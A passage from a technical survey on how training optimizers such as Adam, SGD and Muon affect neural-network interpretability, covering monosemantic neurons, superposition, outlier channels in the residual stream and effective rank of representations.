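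At the switching point, giving a single feature its own dimension results in exactly the same loss as putting two features in superposition. The loss therefore can't determine which arrangement training reaches, but the initialization and the optimizer might.

How well overlapping features can be read also depends on the readout method. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the best linear readout of two features in one dimension explains only half the variance of each, however sparse they are. In the example above, a ReLU readout misses only about 5% of the variance when each feature is present 10% of the time. One optimizer's network could therefore score worse on a linear probe just because it has more superposition, even if a nonlinear readout could recover every feature.

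However, this model can't show whether an optimizer produces single-meaning neurons. Its loss depends on $W$ only through $W^\top W$, which stays the same when the hidden layer rotates, so that layer has no privileged basis. Testing for such neurons requires a nonlinearity in the hidden layer.

### Equal loss, different neurons

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks of this kind. Their data had 512 features, each present in one out of 64 examples, so a typical example contained about eight. A fixed random matrix compressed the features to 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons had to recover the features from those numbers.

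Each neuron's score was its largest response to any one feature divided by the sum of its responses to all 512 features, with each feature tested alone. A neuron that responds to a single feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to all 512 scores about 0.002. Neurons that scored above 0.999 counted as monosemantic.

Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features.

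Jermyn and colleagues worked out how the networks that scored as highly monosemantic solved the task, but could not explain the most polysemantic ones. In one of the networks they explained, each monosemantic neuron had a negative bias that filtered out apparent feature strengths below about 0.4, which were probably interference. When features were four times rarer, interference was less common and the cutoff fell to about 0.3.

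Even the cleanest networks still had about 65 highly polysemantic neurons, close to the number of input dimensions. Together these neurons computed a nearly linear function that slightly raised each output in proportion to its input. They were hard to interpret individually but easy to describe as a group, so counting monosemantic neurons can understate how much of a network a person can understand.

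The negative biases gave Jermyn and colleagues a way to produce monosemantic neurons deliberately. They started the biases around −1, so low that no neuron was active and the gradient was zero. Weight decay on the biases alone then moved them slowly toward zero until neurons began to activate and ordinary learning began. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the final networks minimized the original loss. The method produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, with about the same loss as before.

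| Training choice | Effect on monosemantic neurons |
|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | More |
| Biases that start near −1 | Many more, at all learning rates tested |
| Slower bias decay | More when features are very rare or the task is harder |
| L1 penalty on activations | More, but a strong penalty hurts the task |
| More hidden neurons | More |
| Features present more often | Almost none once about 128 are present at a time |

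The results were similar with GeLU, a smoother activation function, and when some features were much more common than others. These experiments show that training choices can select among equally good solutions that differ in readability. But Jermyn and colleagues trained every network with LAMB, a variant of Adam for large batches that also rescales the step for each layer, so they did not test whether switching between Adam and SGD would have this effect.

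If the learning rate alone can turn a mostly polysemantic network into a mostly monosemantic one, comparing Adam and SGD at one rate each can't separate the optimizer's effect from the learning rate's. The direction of the learning rate's effect fits Andriushchenko and colleagues' conjecture that large steps favor neurons active on few inputs, although their conjecture is about noise in SGD.

In a harder version of the task, the network had to output the absolute difference between two sets of features. The more monosemantic networks had lower losses on this version, so the solutions were no longer equally good. On the original task, networks with 256 to 512 neurons did slightly worse when the negative starting biases made them more monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that networks use polysemantic neurons to cope with having too few neurons.

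### Collisions at initialization

Neurons can also become polysemantic through the chance collisions mentioned earlier. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, explains the mechanism in a model like that of Elhage and colleagues. Unlike theirs, this model has at least as many neurons as features, no biases, exactly one feature in each input, and an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$ that favors representing a feature with few neurons.

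Let $W_{ik}$ be the weight between feature $i$ and neuron $k$, and let $W_i$ be the list of all the weights for feature $i$. If one ignores interference and constant factors, gradient descent changes each nonzero weight at the rate

$$\frac{d|W_{ik}|}{dt}=(1-\|W_i\|^2)\,|W_{ik}|-\lambda .$$

Each weight grows in proportion to its size, but the penalty is the same for all weights. Weights above the threshold $\lambda/(1-\|W_i\|^2)$ therefore grow, and those below it shrink. As the feature's total strength approaches one, the threshold rises until only the largest weight remains. By default, the neuron with the largest initial weight for a feature comes to represent it.

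Two features collide if the same neuron has the largest initial weight for both. With $m$ neurons the chance of this is $1/m$ for each pair, and $n$ features form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of collisions is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this is $4{,}950/1{,}000$, or about five collisions, even though there are ten neurons for every feature. About half of these collisions should last. If the two features have weights of the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them loses that neuron. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative, and the output ReLU separates them without increasing the loss. That leaves roughly $n^2/(4m)$ polysemantic neurons, or 2.5 in this example. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with this formula, which predicts 64 polysemantic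 neurons at the smallest width and four at the largest.

Getting rid of these collisions by adding neurons would take far more neurons than features. A network with as many neurons as features doesn't need superposition, but with 100 features it would take about 5,000 neurons to bring the expected number of collisions below one. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests changing the course of training instead. One could copy a shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and continue training in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

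The result may depend heavily on the data. A commenter on the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if features sometimes appeared together, because sharing a neuron would then cause errors. The reply was that most pairs of unrelated features rarely appear together in practice. Jermyn and colleagues' experiments give the commenter's prediction some support. With 512 features and 1,024 neurons, the formula predicts about 64 neurons shared by two features, yet in their best network nearly every feature had its own neuron. Each of their examples contained about eight features. However, their networks also had biases and a different design, which could also explain the difference.

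Staying near initialization would not prevent collisions. In the lazy regime, no neuron would win the competition for a feature, so each feature would stay spread over many neurons and each neuron would respond weakly to many features. Even after large weight changes, the collisions remain if the neuron that started with the largest weight for a feature still wins. Removing a collision requires changing which neuron wins.

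Switching to sign descent wouldn't obviously help either. It raises every weight above the threshold by the same amount, whereas gradient descent raises larger weights faster. But in the simplified equation, a smaller weight never overtakes a larger one under either rule, so the predicted collisions are the same. Interference or small-batch noise could change this, but nobody seems to have tested it. Das and colleagues' finding that Adam networks depend less on the initial scale doesn't settle the question, because doubling all the initial weights doesn't change which neuron has the largest weight.

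### Faster grokking with Muon

Modular arithmetic is another task with a known, readable solution, the circular algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025) compared Muon with AdamW on seven numerical tasks, mostly modular arithmetic, using a transformer with three versions of the softmax function. Across all configurations, grokking began on average at epoch 102.89 with Muon and 153.09 with AdamW, so Muon needed about a third fewer epochs.

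This measures how quickly the networks grok. If grokking marks a network's exit from the lazy regime, Muon networks leave it sooner, but they could still learn a different algorithm or a messier version of the same one. A direct test would compare the weights of the two trained networks, for instance by counting the circles each uses to represent the numbers and measuring how much of its output those circles explain.

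### Fractured representations

In 2025 Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues proposed that gradient-based training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations, in which a single concept is spread across many neurons and each neuron mixes several concepts. Their evidence came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network generates each picture by computing each pixel's color from its position.

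Researchers converted evolved networks into ordinary layered ones and used SGD to train other networks to produce the same pictures. The networks' outputs matched closely, but their internal representations differed. Parts of the evolved networks corresponded to meaningful aspects of the image, such as its symmetry, while small changes to the SGD networks' weights tended to distort the picture incoherently.

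This again shows that networks with nearly the same output can differ in readability. But it compares gradient training with evolution guided by people, so it doesn't show whether one gradient-based optimizer is better than another. Evolved networks also have unusually few connections, and this wiring may itself make them more readable. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept an evolved network's wiring but retrained most of its weights with Adam, and some of the orderly structure returned, including symmetric features.

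Do and colleagues also compared Adam with Muon on the Picbreeder images. They repeatedly removed neurons that closely duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the remaining network. To score a network, they changed one weight at a time and had a vision-language model compare the new picture with the original. Networks trained with Muon scored higher than those trained with Adam, especially when Muon used 20 Newton–Schulz steps instead of five.

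This is weak evidence that Muon makes networks more readable, because Muon also reached a lower training loss, and Do and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the better fit. It is also unclear what the score measures. They describe it as the share of weights that can change without altering what the picture depicts, which would include weights that have no effect. Yet their prompt tells the vision-language model to answer "yes" if the picture has changed meaningfully. Depth also mattered a great deal. On a picture of a skull, a network with 12 layers developed visibly orderly features, but networks with 11 or 13 did not.

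Do and colleagues ran a more direct test on a task with known parts. The input has three bits, each of which switches on one striped pattern, and the network has to draw the sum of the active patterns. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, they computed its correlation $c_p$ with each of the three bits and then its selectivity,

$$\frac{\max_p c_p^2}{\sum_p c_p^2}.$$

A neuron whose correlations with the three bits are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 has a selectivity of 0.82, while one that correlates equally with all three has a selectivity of 0.33. Do and colleagues rescaled the average selectivity so that 0.33 became zero, and counted a trained network as compositional if the rescaled average was above 0.6.

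They ran this test with SGD, Adam and Muon. All three did best with two hidden layers of six neurons. At that size, Muon produced the largest share of compositional networks and Adam the smallest. This is the closest to a direct comparison of monosemanticity across the three optimizers, and it goes against the idea that Adam makes neurons more readable than SGD does.

The evidence is thin, though. Do and colleagues rank the optimizers but don't report the size of the differences. They used one learning rate per optimizer, and Jermyn and colleagues' results show how much that choice can matter. The training set had only eight examples, and the input already kept the three features separate, so a neuron could become selective by copying one bit. They ran the main experiment ten times for each architecture. If the optimizer comparison used the same number, a single run would change the share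 by ten percentage points.

Do and colleagues suggest that Muon helps because it makes the updates to different neurons more distinct, which encourages the neurons to specialize. Specialization could help when each neuron should handle a separate part, but hurt when several tasks should share one. In the seven-source experiment in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, simplified Muon learned separate solutions where SGD found a common one.

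### A dictionary trained with SGD and Adam

Researchers also use an optimizer to train the tools they use to find features. In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, Oursland (2026) trained a dictionary-style model with one layer of 64 ReLU units on images of handwritten digits. Unlike an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the model doesn't reconstruct its input. Its loss encourages at least one unit to match each image closely, and penalties keep the units active and prevent them from duplicating one another. Oursland then tested how well a linear classifier could identify the digit from the 64 outputs.

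| Learning rate | SGD loss | SGD accuracy | Adam loss | Adam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −520 | 92.2% | −745 | 92.9% |
| 0.001 | −676 | 92.6% | −999 | 93.5% |
| 0.01 | −795 | 93.6% | −1,215 | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | −967 | 93.5% | −1,420 | 93.1% |

Adam reached a much lower loss at every learning rate, but the accuracies were almost the same. Oursland concludes that the loss can fall in ways that don't improve the features, but doesn't identify them. Conversely, Jermyn and colleagues found very different neurons in models with equal losses. In both cases, the loss is a poor guide to the quality of the features.

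The two optimizers could have produced equally useful units that differ in how easy they are to interpret, because classification accuracy doesn't measure how readable individual units are. Accuracy also had little room to vary, since a linear classifier gets about 92% from the raw pixels. Oursland showed pictures of the units in an Adam-trained model, many of which resembled digits, but didn't show the same pictures for SGD.

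### The missing comparison in language models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained language models that differ only in their optimizer and compared their sparse autoencoder features or the monosemanticity of their neurons, so the direct evidence comes from tiny networks.

The nearest match is the study by Ruan and colleagues, who trained GPT-2-style models with 124 million and 354 million parameters using either Adam or Muon. They used the same architecture, data, training budget and method of searching for good settings for both optimizers. The Muon models were more robust to corrupted text and performed better after fine-tuning on new text. As with their image networks, this is only indirect evidence about interpretability. Because fine-tuning changed all the weights, the final performance depends on how well a model adapts as well as on the features it started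 with.

Applying sparse autoencoders to such a pair of models would not by itself give an answer, because two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the number of tokens used to train autoencoders on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. With 50 million tokens, one type of autoencoder reconstructed the activations almost as well as a reference trained on 500 million, yet only 29% of its features closely matched the reference's. With five million tokens, 2% did. A difference between the features of an Adam model and a Muon model would therefore mean little unless it was larger than the differences among autoencoders trained on just one of those models.

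The choice of score also matters. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A comparison of optimizers would need tests that these barely trained autoencoders fail. Otherwise, it could rate two models as equally interpretable based on scores that barely measure interpretability.

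## Adam and the coordinates of the residual stream, from 2023

Several groups have compared optimizers in language models by checking whether single coordinates of the residual stream stand out from the rest, which is simpler than comparing dictionary features. A few coordinates grow far larger than the others when the model is trained with Adam, but this hardly happens with SGD.

### The symmetry of the residual stream

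As described earlier, one can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing the function the model computes. If a rotation $R$ turns the stream $x$ into $Rx$, each matrix that reads from it has to change from $W_{\text{in}}$ to $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$, and each matrix that writes to it from $W_{\text{out}}$ to $RW_{\text{out}}$. Then

$$(W_{\text{in}}R^\top)(Rx)=W_{\text{in}}x,$$

so each layer receives the same numbers as before. The usual exception is layer normalization, which rescales the stream before a layer reads it. The standard version subtracts the average coordinate and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, so it depends slightly on the axes. A version that only divides by the vector's length and applies one shared scale does not.

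SGD respects this symmetry. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give a short proof. Rotating the weights $w$ rotates the gradient with them, so a step from the rotated weights is

$$Rw-\eta R\nabla f(w)=R\bigl(w-\eta\nabla f(w)\bigr),$$

which is the ordinary step, rotated. Two runs that start as rotated copies of each other remain so throughout training, a property called rotational equivariance. Momentum preserves it. So does weight decay, as *Do Words Matter?* (2026) notes, because rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared weights. The random initialization must also favor no direction. Normally distributed weights meet this condition, but uniformly distributed ones don't quite.

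Adam breaks the symmetry because it squares each gradient entry separately, and rotating a list of numbers before squaring them gives a different result from rotating afterwards. Sign descent also depends on the choice of coordinates, as the two-by-two example in the first section showed. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proved which optimizers respect rotations of the coordinates that two matrices share. A rule that uses only the current gradient $G$ respects them exactly when its update has the form $H(GG^\top)\,G$, where $H$ is some matrix computed from $GG^\top$. Muon without momentum has this form, with $H=(GG^\top)^{-1/2}$. Shampoo and SGD with momentum also respect these rotations, while Adam, RMSProp and sign descent don't.

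Singh tested this on pairs of transformers that computed the same function at the start of training. The models in each pair differed only by a rotation inside each attention head, applied to both the query and key matrices, which leaves every attention score unchanged. Under gradient descent, the two models stayed as close as two runs that differ by a perturbation of $10^{-7}$. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products were 56% apart in relative Frobenius distance.

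The choice of coordinates can also affect whether training finds simple structure. Singh had nine optimizers reconstruct a hidden 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. All nine fit the measurements, but every run of the four equivariant optimizers had a lower relative error (at most 0.313) than any run of the other five (at least 0.337). Adam's error was about 0.57, and it fell to 0.20 when all the weights shared one adaptive scale, so most of the error came from scaling coordinates separately rather than from adaptive scaling itself. The pattern has exceptions. An equivariant method that Singh designed did worse than Adam, and sign descent with momentum recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate decayed slowly enough.

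Changing a model's weights without changing its function can still change how SGD trains it. For example, doubling a query matrix and halving its key matrix leaves every attention score the same, but it halves the query gradient and doubles the key gradient. Relative to its size, the query matrix then moves a quarter as far per step as before, and the key matrix moves four times as far. Kim (2026) proved in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that no standard optimizer corrects for this under a shared learning rate. The claim that SGD has no preferred description of the network is therefore true for rotations but not for rescalings.

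Equivariance implies only that SGD is as likely to produce any rotated version of a solution as the original. In nearly all of those versions, a large feature spreads over many coordinates. Adam's lack of equivariance allows features to line up with the axes but doesn't explain why they would, so researchers had to measure whether they do.

### Measuring outliers with excess kurtosis

The usual measure is excess kurtosis. For an activation vector with $d$ coordinates $x_i$ and average $\mu$, it is

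$$\kappa=\frac{\frac1d\sum_i(x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i(x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}-3.$$

The fourth power makes the result very sensitive to a few large entries. Subtracting 3 makes the result zero for a normal distribution. Some papers leave out the subtraction and report plain kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution.

The vector $(2,1,1,0,0,-1,-1,-2)$ has a mean of 0, a mean square of 1.5 and a mean fourth power of 4.5, so its excess kurtosis is $4.5/2.25-3=-1$. Changing the first entry from 2 to 20 raises the mean to 2.25, the mean squared deviation to about 45.9 and the mean fourth power of the deviations to about 12,484, so the excess kurtosis rises to 2.9. The maximum for $d$ numbers is roughly $d-5$, so 2.9 is nearly the highest possible value for eight numbers, and wide models can score far higher than narrow ones.

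Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why the expected score is zero when there is no privileged basis. In that case each feature points in a random direction, and the coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a normal distribution. Adding several such features gives another normal distribution. A clearly positive score therefore indicates a privileged basis, but a score of zero doesn't rule one out, since features could line up perfectly with the axes and have normally distributed strengths.

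### From suspicion to a direct test

Elhage and colleagues started from Tim Dettmers's observation that certain residual-stream coordinates in large transformers, called outlier channels, reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, a feature of strength 100 in a stream of 1,280 dimensions would contribute only about 2.8 to each coordinate, so something had to be concentrating its strength in a few coordinates.

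"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" reproduced the unusually large activations in a few coordinates, using a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded an absolute value of 6 somewhere in a large batch of text. The kurtosis of the activations was far above the value for a normal distribution, and it fell almost exactly to that value after a random rotation.

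Layer normalization was an obvious possible cause of the heavy tails. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that has one shared scale, and the model performed equally well, but its tails were, if anything, heavier. Another possible cause was limited numerical precision. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. To test this, they randomly rotated the weights of a trained model. The loss changed by less than it does between random seeds.

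They then trained two new models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the stream and the reverse when it wrote to it. In the other, each read and each write had its own rotation. Both learned as well as the original, and neither had outlier channels in the stream. But in the model with a shared rotation, the outliers reappeared once the activations were rotated into the coordinates in which the layers compute. With separate rotations, they almost disappeared there too. The outliers thus depend on many layers using the same coordinates, and the model can perform well without the outliers.

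Adam was the most likely remaining cause, because it normalizes updates in the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues attributed the effect to Adam only tentatively, since they had reached that conclusion by elimination and had not trained a model with another optimizer.

In 2024 two researchers ran that comparison on a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. Excess kurtosis rose past 100 by the end of training with Adam but stayed near zero throughout when they used SGD with momentum. The SGD model developed no outliers even though they trained it for about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that the optimizer causes the outliers in that setting, though it comes from one very small model.

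In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters. Their table reports plain kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum (8 times as long) | 5.0 | 25.3 |
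| SGD without momentum (8 times as long) | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The model trained using SGD with momentum predicted text slightly better than the Adam model, so poor training can't explain the SGD model's low kurtosis. RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without the averaging of gradients, also produced outliers. This suggests that they come from dividing by each weight's typical gradient size.

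### Removing the outliers

Most of this research aims to help companies run language models more cheaply by quantizing them, which means storing numbers with only 4 or 8 bits. One huge activation stretches the range those bits must cover and leaves little precision for the other values. Attempts to fix this problem also serve as experiments on what causes the outliers.

OrthoAdam, introduced by Kaul and colleagues, performs Adam's division in different coordinates. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, runs Adam on the result, and rotates the step back before updating the weights. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average kurtosis fell from 352 to 3.0. For the first token of a text, where the largest outliers occur, it fell from 1,657 to 3.1. Perplexity stayed about the same, at 13.3 compared with 13.4.

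OrthoAdam achieved this together with a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. An ordinary head has to put its attention somewhere and often puts it on the first token. In the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model, OrthoAdam with the ordinary softmax cut kurtosis from 142 to 20 for later tokens, but only from 515 to 446 for the first. In a Llama-style model of the same size, it had almost no effect until Kaul and colleagues also changed the softmax. Even with OrthoAdam and the new softmax, giving each coordinate its own normalization scale raised kurtosis from 3 to 381.

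He, Noci and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view with a different approach in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. They compared AdamW with SOAP, which runs Adam in coordinates derived from Shampoo's row and column correlations. Their version of kurtosis measures how unequal the coordinates' typical sizes are and has a minimum of 1, so its values aren't comparable with the others here. In a standard 125-million-parameter model, it was 61.4 with AdamW and 5.1 with SOAP. Eight-bit quantization raised the AdamW model's perplexity from 15.4 to 59.0, but the SOAP model's only from 14.8 to 16.4.

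He et al. also found smaller outliers with a lower learning rate or a larger $\epsilon$, which weakens Adam's coordinate-by-coordinate scaling. Changing the architecture could be as effective as changing the optimizer. Of two 7-billion-parameter models trained with AdamW, the standard one had an average kurtosis above 600, while the one with a redesigned block that lacks the usual normalization layers peaked below 10. He et al. conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization and Adam's scaling.

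*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Muon's equivariance is enough by itself to solve the problem. The models had 1.4 billion parameters and were each trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361 |
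| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings, single-scale normalization and an embedding projection | 0.04 |

The usual way of training with Muon, shown in the second row, removed very little of the effect. Adam still trained the embeddings, and normalization still gave each coordinate its own scale. The embedding projection in the last row is a learned matrix that spreads any outliers from the embeddings over many coordinates. Two partial versions of the recipe scored 67 and 703. A model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens with the full recipe also stayed free of outliers.

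Given these results, a language model trained with Muon may still have a privileged basis. Fine-tuning with Muon may weaken that basis a little. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found slightly lower activation kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks.

### Are the coordinates easier to read?

A privileged basis could make the residual stream much easier to interpret. If Adam aligned features with the axes, researchers could read the stream one coordinate at a time without a dictionary, as they sometimes can with neurons. Adam may instead create only a few large channels that mean little.

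Excess kurtosis cannot distinguish these possibilities. Suppose that each of 1,280 coordinates stands for one feature, and that 1% of them are active at equal strength on a given input. The excess kurtosis is about 95. It is also about 95 if 1,279 coordinates are random noise and one is always 22 times their typical size. The first stream would be ideal for interpretation and the second useless, and they differ in whether the large coordinates change with the input.

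In the models that Kaul and colleagues examined, the same channels were outliers whatever the text was, and the largest weights were the ones acting on those channels. Kaul and colleagues therefore hypothesize that outlier channels are an artifact of the optimizer and don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the input. A channel that is always active could still serve a function inside the model, such as setting a baseline for attention. But Park and colleagues' outlier-free model averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, against 41.5 for the Adam model, so a model can evidently perform any such function without outlier channels. The outlier-free model's attention heads still concentrated on particular tokens.

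*QuaRot* (2024) gives another reason to doubt that large channels make a model more readable. It rotates a model's weights after training, which removes the outlier channels without changing the output. The rotated model represents the same features in the same arrangement relative to one another, so any measure that changes under the rotation, such as excess kurtosis, describes the axes rather than the representation. Effective rank doesn't change under rotation, so it can't detect basis alignment.

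The evidence makes it less likely that smaller features line up with the ordinary coordinates. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared several sets of directions in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small model trained with Adam. For each direction, a language model read text that activated it, wrote an explanation, and used the explanation to predict the direction's activation on other text. The direction's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Directions from a sparse autoencoder scored higher on average than the original coordinates or random directions, although the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last.

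In one example, the autoencoder found a feature that was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the probability the model gave to the "s" that often follows one. But the coordinate that best tracked apostrophes carried different information at different activation levels. If Adam had given features their own coordinates in this model, a coordinate for apostrophes would have been easy to find.

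This comparison includes no SGD-trained model, so Adam could have made the coordinates somewhat more readable. Maes and colleagues show that Adam does exploit some structure in the standard coordinates. When they ran Adam in randomly rotated coordinates spanning all the weights, a GPT-2 model trained 16% more slowly. But mixing only the weights that feed the same neuron did not slow training. In a matrix that reads from the residual stream, those weights correspond one to one with the stream's coordinates, so Adam didn't appear to need those coordinates when training such matrices.

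The write-up of the TinyStories experiment mentions early evidence that dictionary features point along the outlier channels, but it gives no data and leaves the question to future work. Even if the claim is right, a feature could match an outlier channel simply because the channel is large. In a stream of 1,280 coordinates, a single channel at 20 times the typical size makes up 24% of the squared length, so training strongly favors an autoencoder that reconstructs that channel well, whether or not the channel means anything.

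A fair test would measure how closely each dictionary feature aligns with a single axis. For a direction of length one, the largest squared coordinate measures this. It is 1 for a direction exactly on an axis and, in 512 dimensions, about 0.02 for a random one. A researcher could compare this number across dictionaries from an Adam model and an SGD model with the same loss, leaving out the outlier channels, and then check whether the better-aligned features are also easier to explain. The autoencoders could confound the comparison, because researchers usually train those with Adam too, which could bias the dictionary's own weights toward their axes. The experiment would take little compute at a small scale, since the 12-million-parameter Adam model trains in under 15 minutes on one modern GPU.

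Until someone runs that experiment, the best-supported effect of outlier channels on interpretation is distorted measurements. If the activations of two unrelated inputs share one constant channel at 20 times the typical size, again among 1,280 coordinates, their cosine similarity is about 0.24 instead of near zero. At 100 times the typical size, it is 0.89. A researcher comparing an Adam model with an SGD model could mistake the inflated similarity for a real difference in how the models organize concepts. Subtracting each channel's average removes the constant part, and leaving out the first token removes many of the most extreme values.

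### Directions that depend on the content

A direction in the residual stream can be special without being a coordinate axis. In 2026, Guda argued that some of the stream's privileged geometry depends on which token the model is about to output. Each possible next token has its own direction in the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. If the model is about to output "Paris", Guda starts with the direction for "Paris", removes it from the activations, and sorts the remaining directions by how much the activations vary along them across prompts.

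Guda then disturbed different groups of these directions in ten models while they continued a story. Randomly rotating the activations within the most variable group changed the first token in 64% of cases and often changed the kind of response, for instance from a story to a remark about the request. Disturbing the next group usually left the first few tokens unchanged but altered the story's content later. On average, the text first differed from the original at about token 1 for the first group, token 6 for the second and token 23 for a random group.

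The evidence that these directions are privileged is weaker than the evidence for outlier channels. Directions that vary more carry more of the activation, so disturbing them should have larger effects whatever the starting point. Guda acknowledges that the random group isn't a clean control and suggests repeating the analysis with the directions of other tokens, which would show whether the predicted token matters. Guda also reports an angle of 84 to 87 degrees between the predicted token's direction and the main directions of variation, but this is not very striking because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of 90.

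If the finding holds, the structure it describes can arise without Adam. Rotating the whole model also rotates the unembedding directions, so the ordering around the predicted token stays the same. A network trained with SGD could have this structure without any outlier channels, and a researcher who measured only kurtosis would miss it.

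## Representation spectra under AdamW, Muon and Shampoo, from 2025

Since 2025, several groups have compared optimizers by the number of directions in which a layer's activations vary. Unlike excess kurtosis, this number doesn't depend on which axes are used to describe the layer. Activations usually vary in more directions in networks trained with Muon than in those trained with Adam, and most of these groups treat that as an advantage. It could be good or bad for interpretability, because we can't tell from the number of directions how many features share them.

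### Two ways to count directions

Suppose a researcher records a layer's activations on many inputs, subtracts their average, and divides the remaining variance among perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the activations vary most. Each direction then has a share $p_i$ of the variance, and the list of shares is the layer's spectrum. Few shares are exactly zero, so counting the nonzero ones would give nearly the full width of the layer. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, use two smoother counts:

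$$R_{\text{soft}}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr),\qquad R_{\text{hard}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

Soft rank, which most papers call effective rank, is the exponential of the spectrum's entropy. If four directions have equal shares, the soft and hard ranks are both 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the soft rank is 2.56. The squared shares add up to 0.52, so the hard rank is 1/0.52, or 1.92.

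Hard rank mostly counts strong directions because squaring makes small shares of the variance nearly negligible. Suppose one direction in a layer carries half the variance and 1,000 weak directions split the other half equally. The soft rank is then 63 and the hard rank is 4. If 2,000 weak directions split that half instead, the soft rank rises to 89 and the hard rank stays at 4.

### Wider layers and rare tokens

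A wider layer has room for more directions, but the trained model may not use them. Jha and Reagen tested this in the feed-forward layers of GPT-style models, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. With each optimizer, they trained eight versions of a model that has 160 million parameters at its usual width, varying the feed-forward width from 768 to 6,144 neurons, and four versions of a 350-million-parameter model. They then fitted a power law for each optimizer, rank $\propto$ width$^\beta$.

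They fitted it separately for frequent, mid-frequency and rare tokens, with each group making up about a third of the training text. The frequent group has only 30 token types, and the rare group has 49,059. The table gives the exponents for the smaller model.

| Tokens | Hard rank, AdamW | Hard rank, Muon | Soft rank, AdamW | Soft rank, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
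| Middling | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Rare | 0.44 | 1.02 | 0.62 | 1.03 |

For rare tokens, an exponent of 0.44 means that doubling the width raises the hard rank by 36%, while with an exponent of 1.02 the hard rank slightly more than doubles. In the larger model, the exponents were 0.39 for AdamW and 1.13 for Muon.

The direction of this difference is more reliable than its size. Jha and Reagen trained each combination of optimizer and width only once, and AdamW's exponent of 0.44 has a fitting uncertainty of 0.31. The gap was narrower when they fitted each layer of the smaller model separately, with median exponents for rare tokens of 0.40 for AdamW and 0.75 for Muon. The Muon runs also used Lion, a sign-based optimizer, for the embeddings and output layer, so the two sets of runs differ in more than the optimizer for the hidden matrices.

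AdamW may also have had poor settings. The runs didn't use warmup, a gradual increase in learning rate at the start that is common in AdamW training, and AdamW's perplexity worsened slightly between the sixth and eighth widths, from 31.7 to 32.4. But trying three learning rates for each optimizer didn't close the gap. AdamW's highest reliable exponent for rare tokens was 0.44, and Muon's lowest was 0.80.

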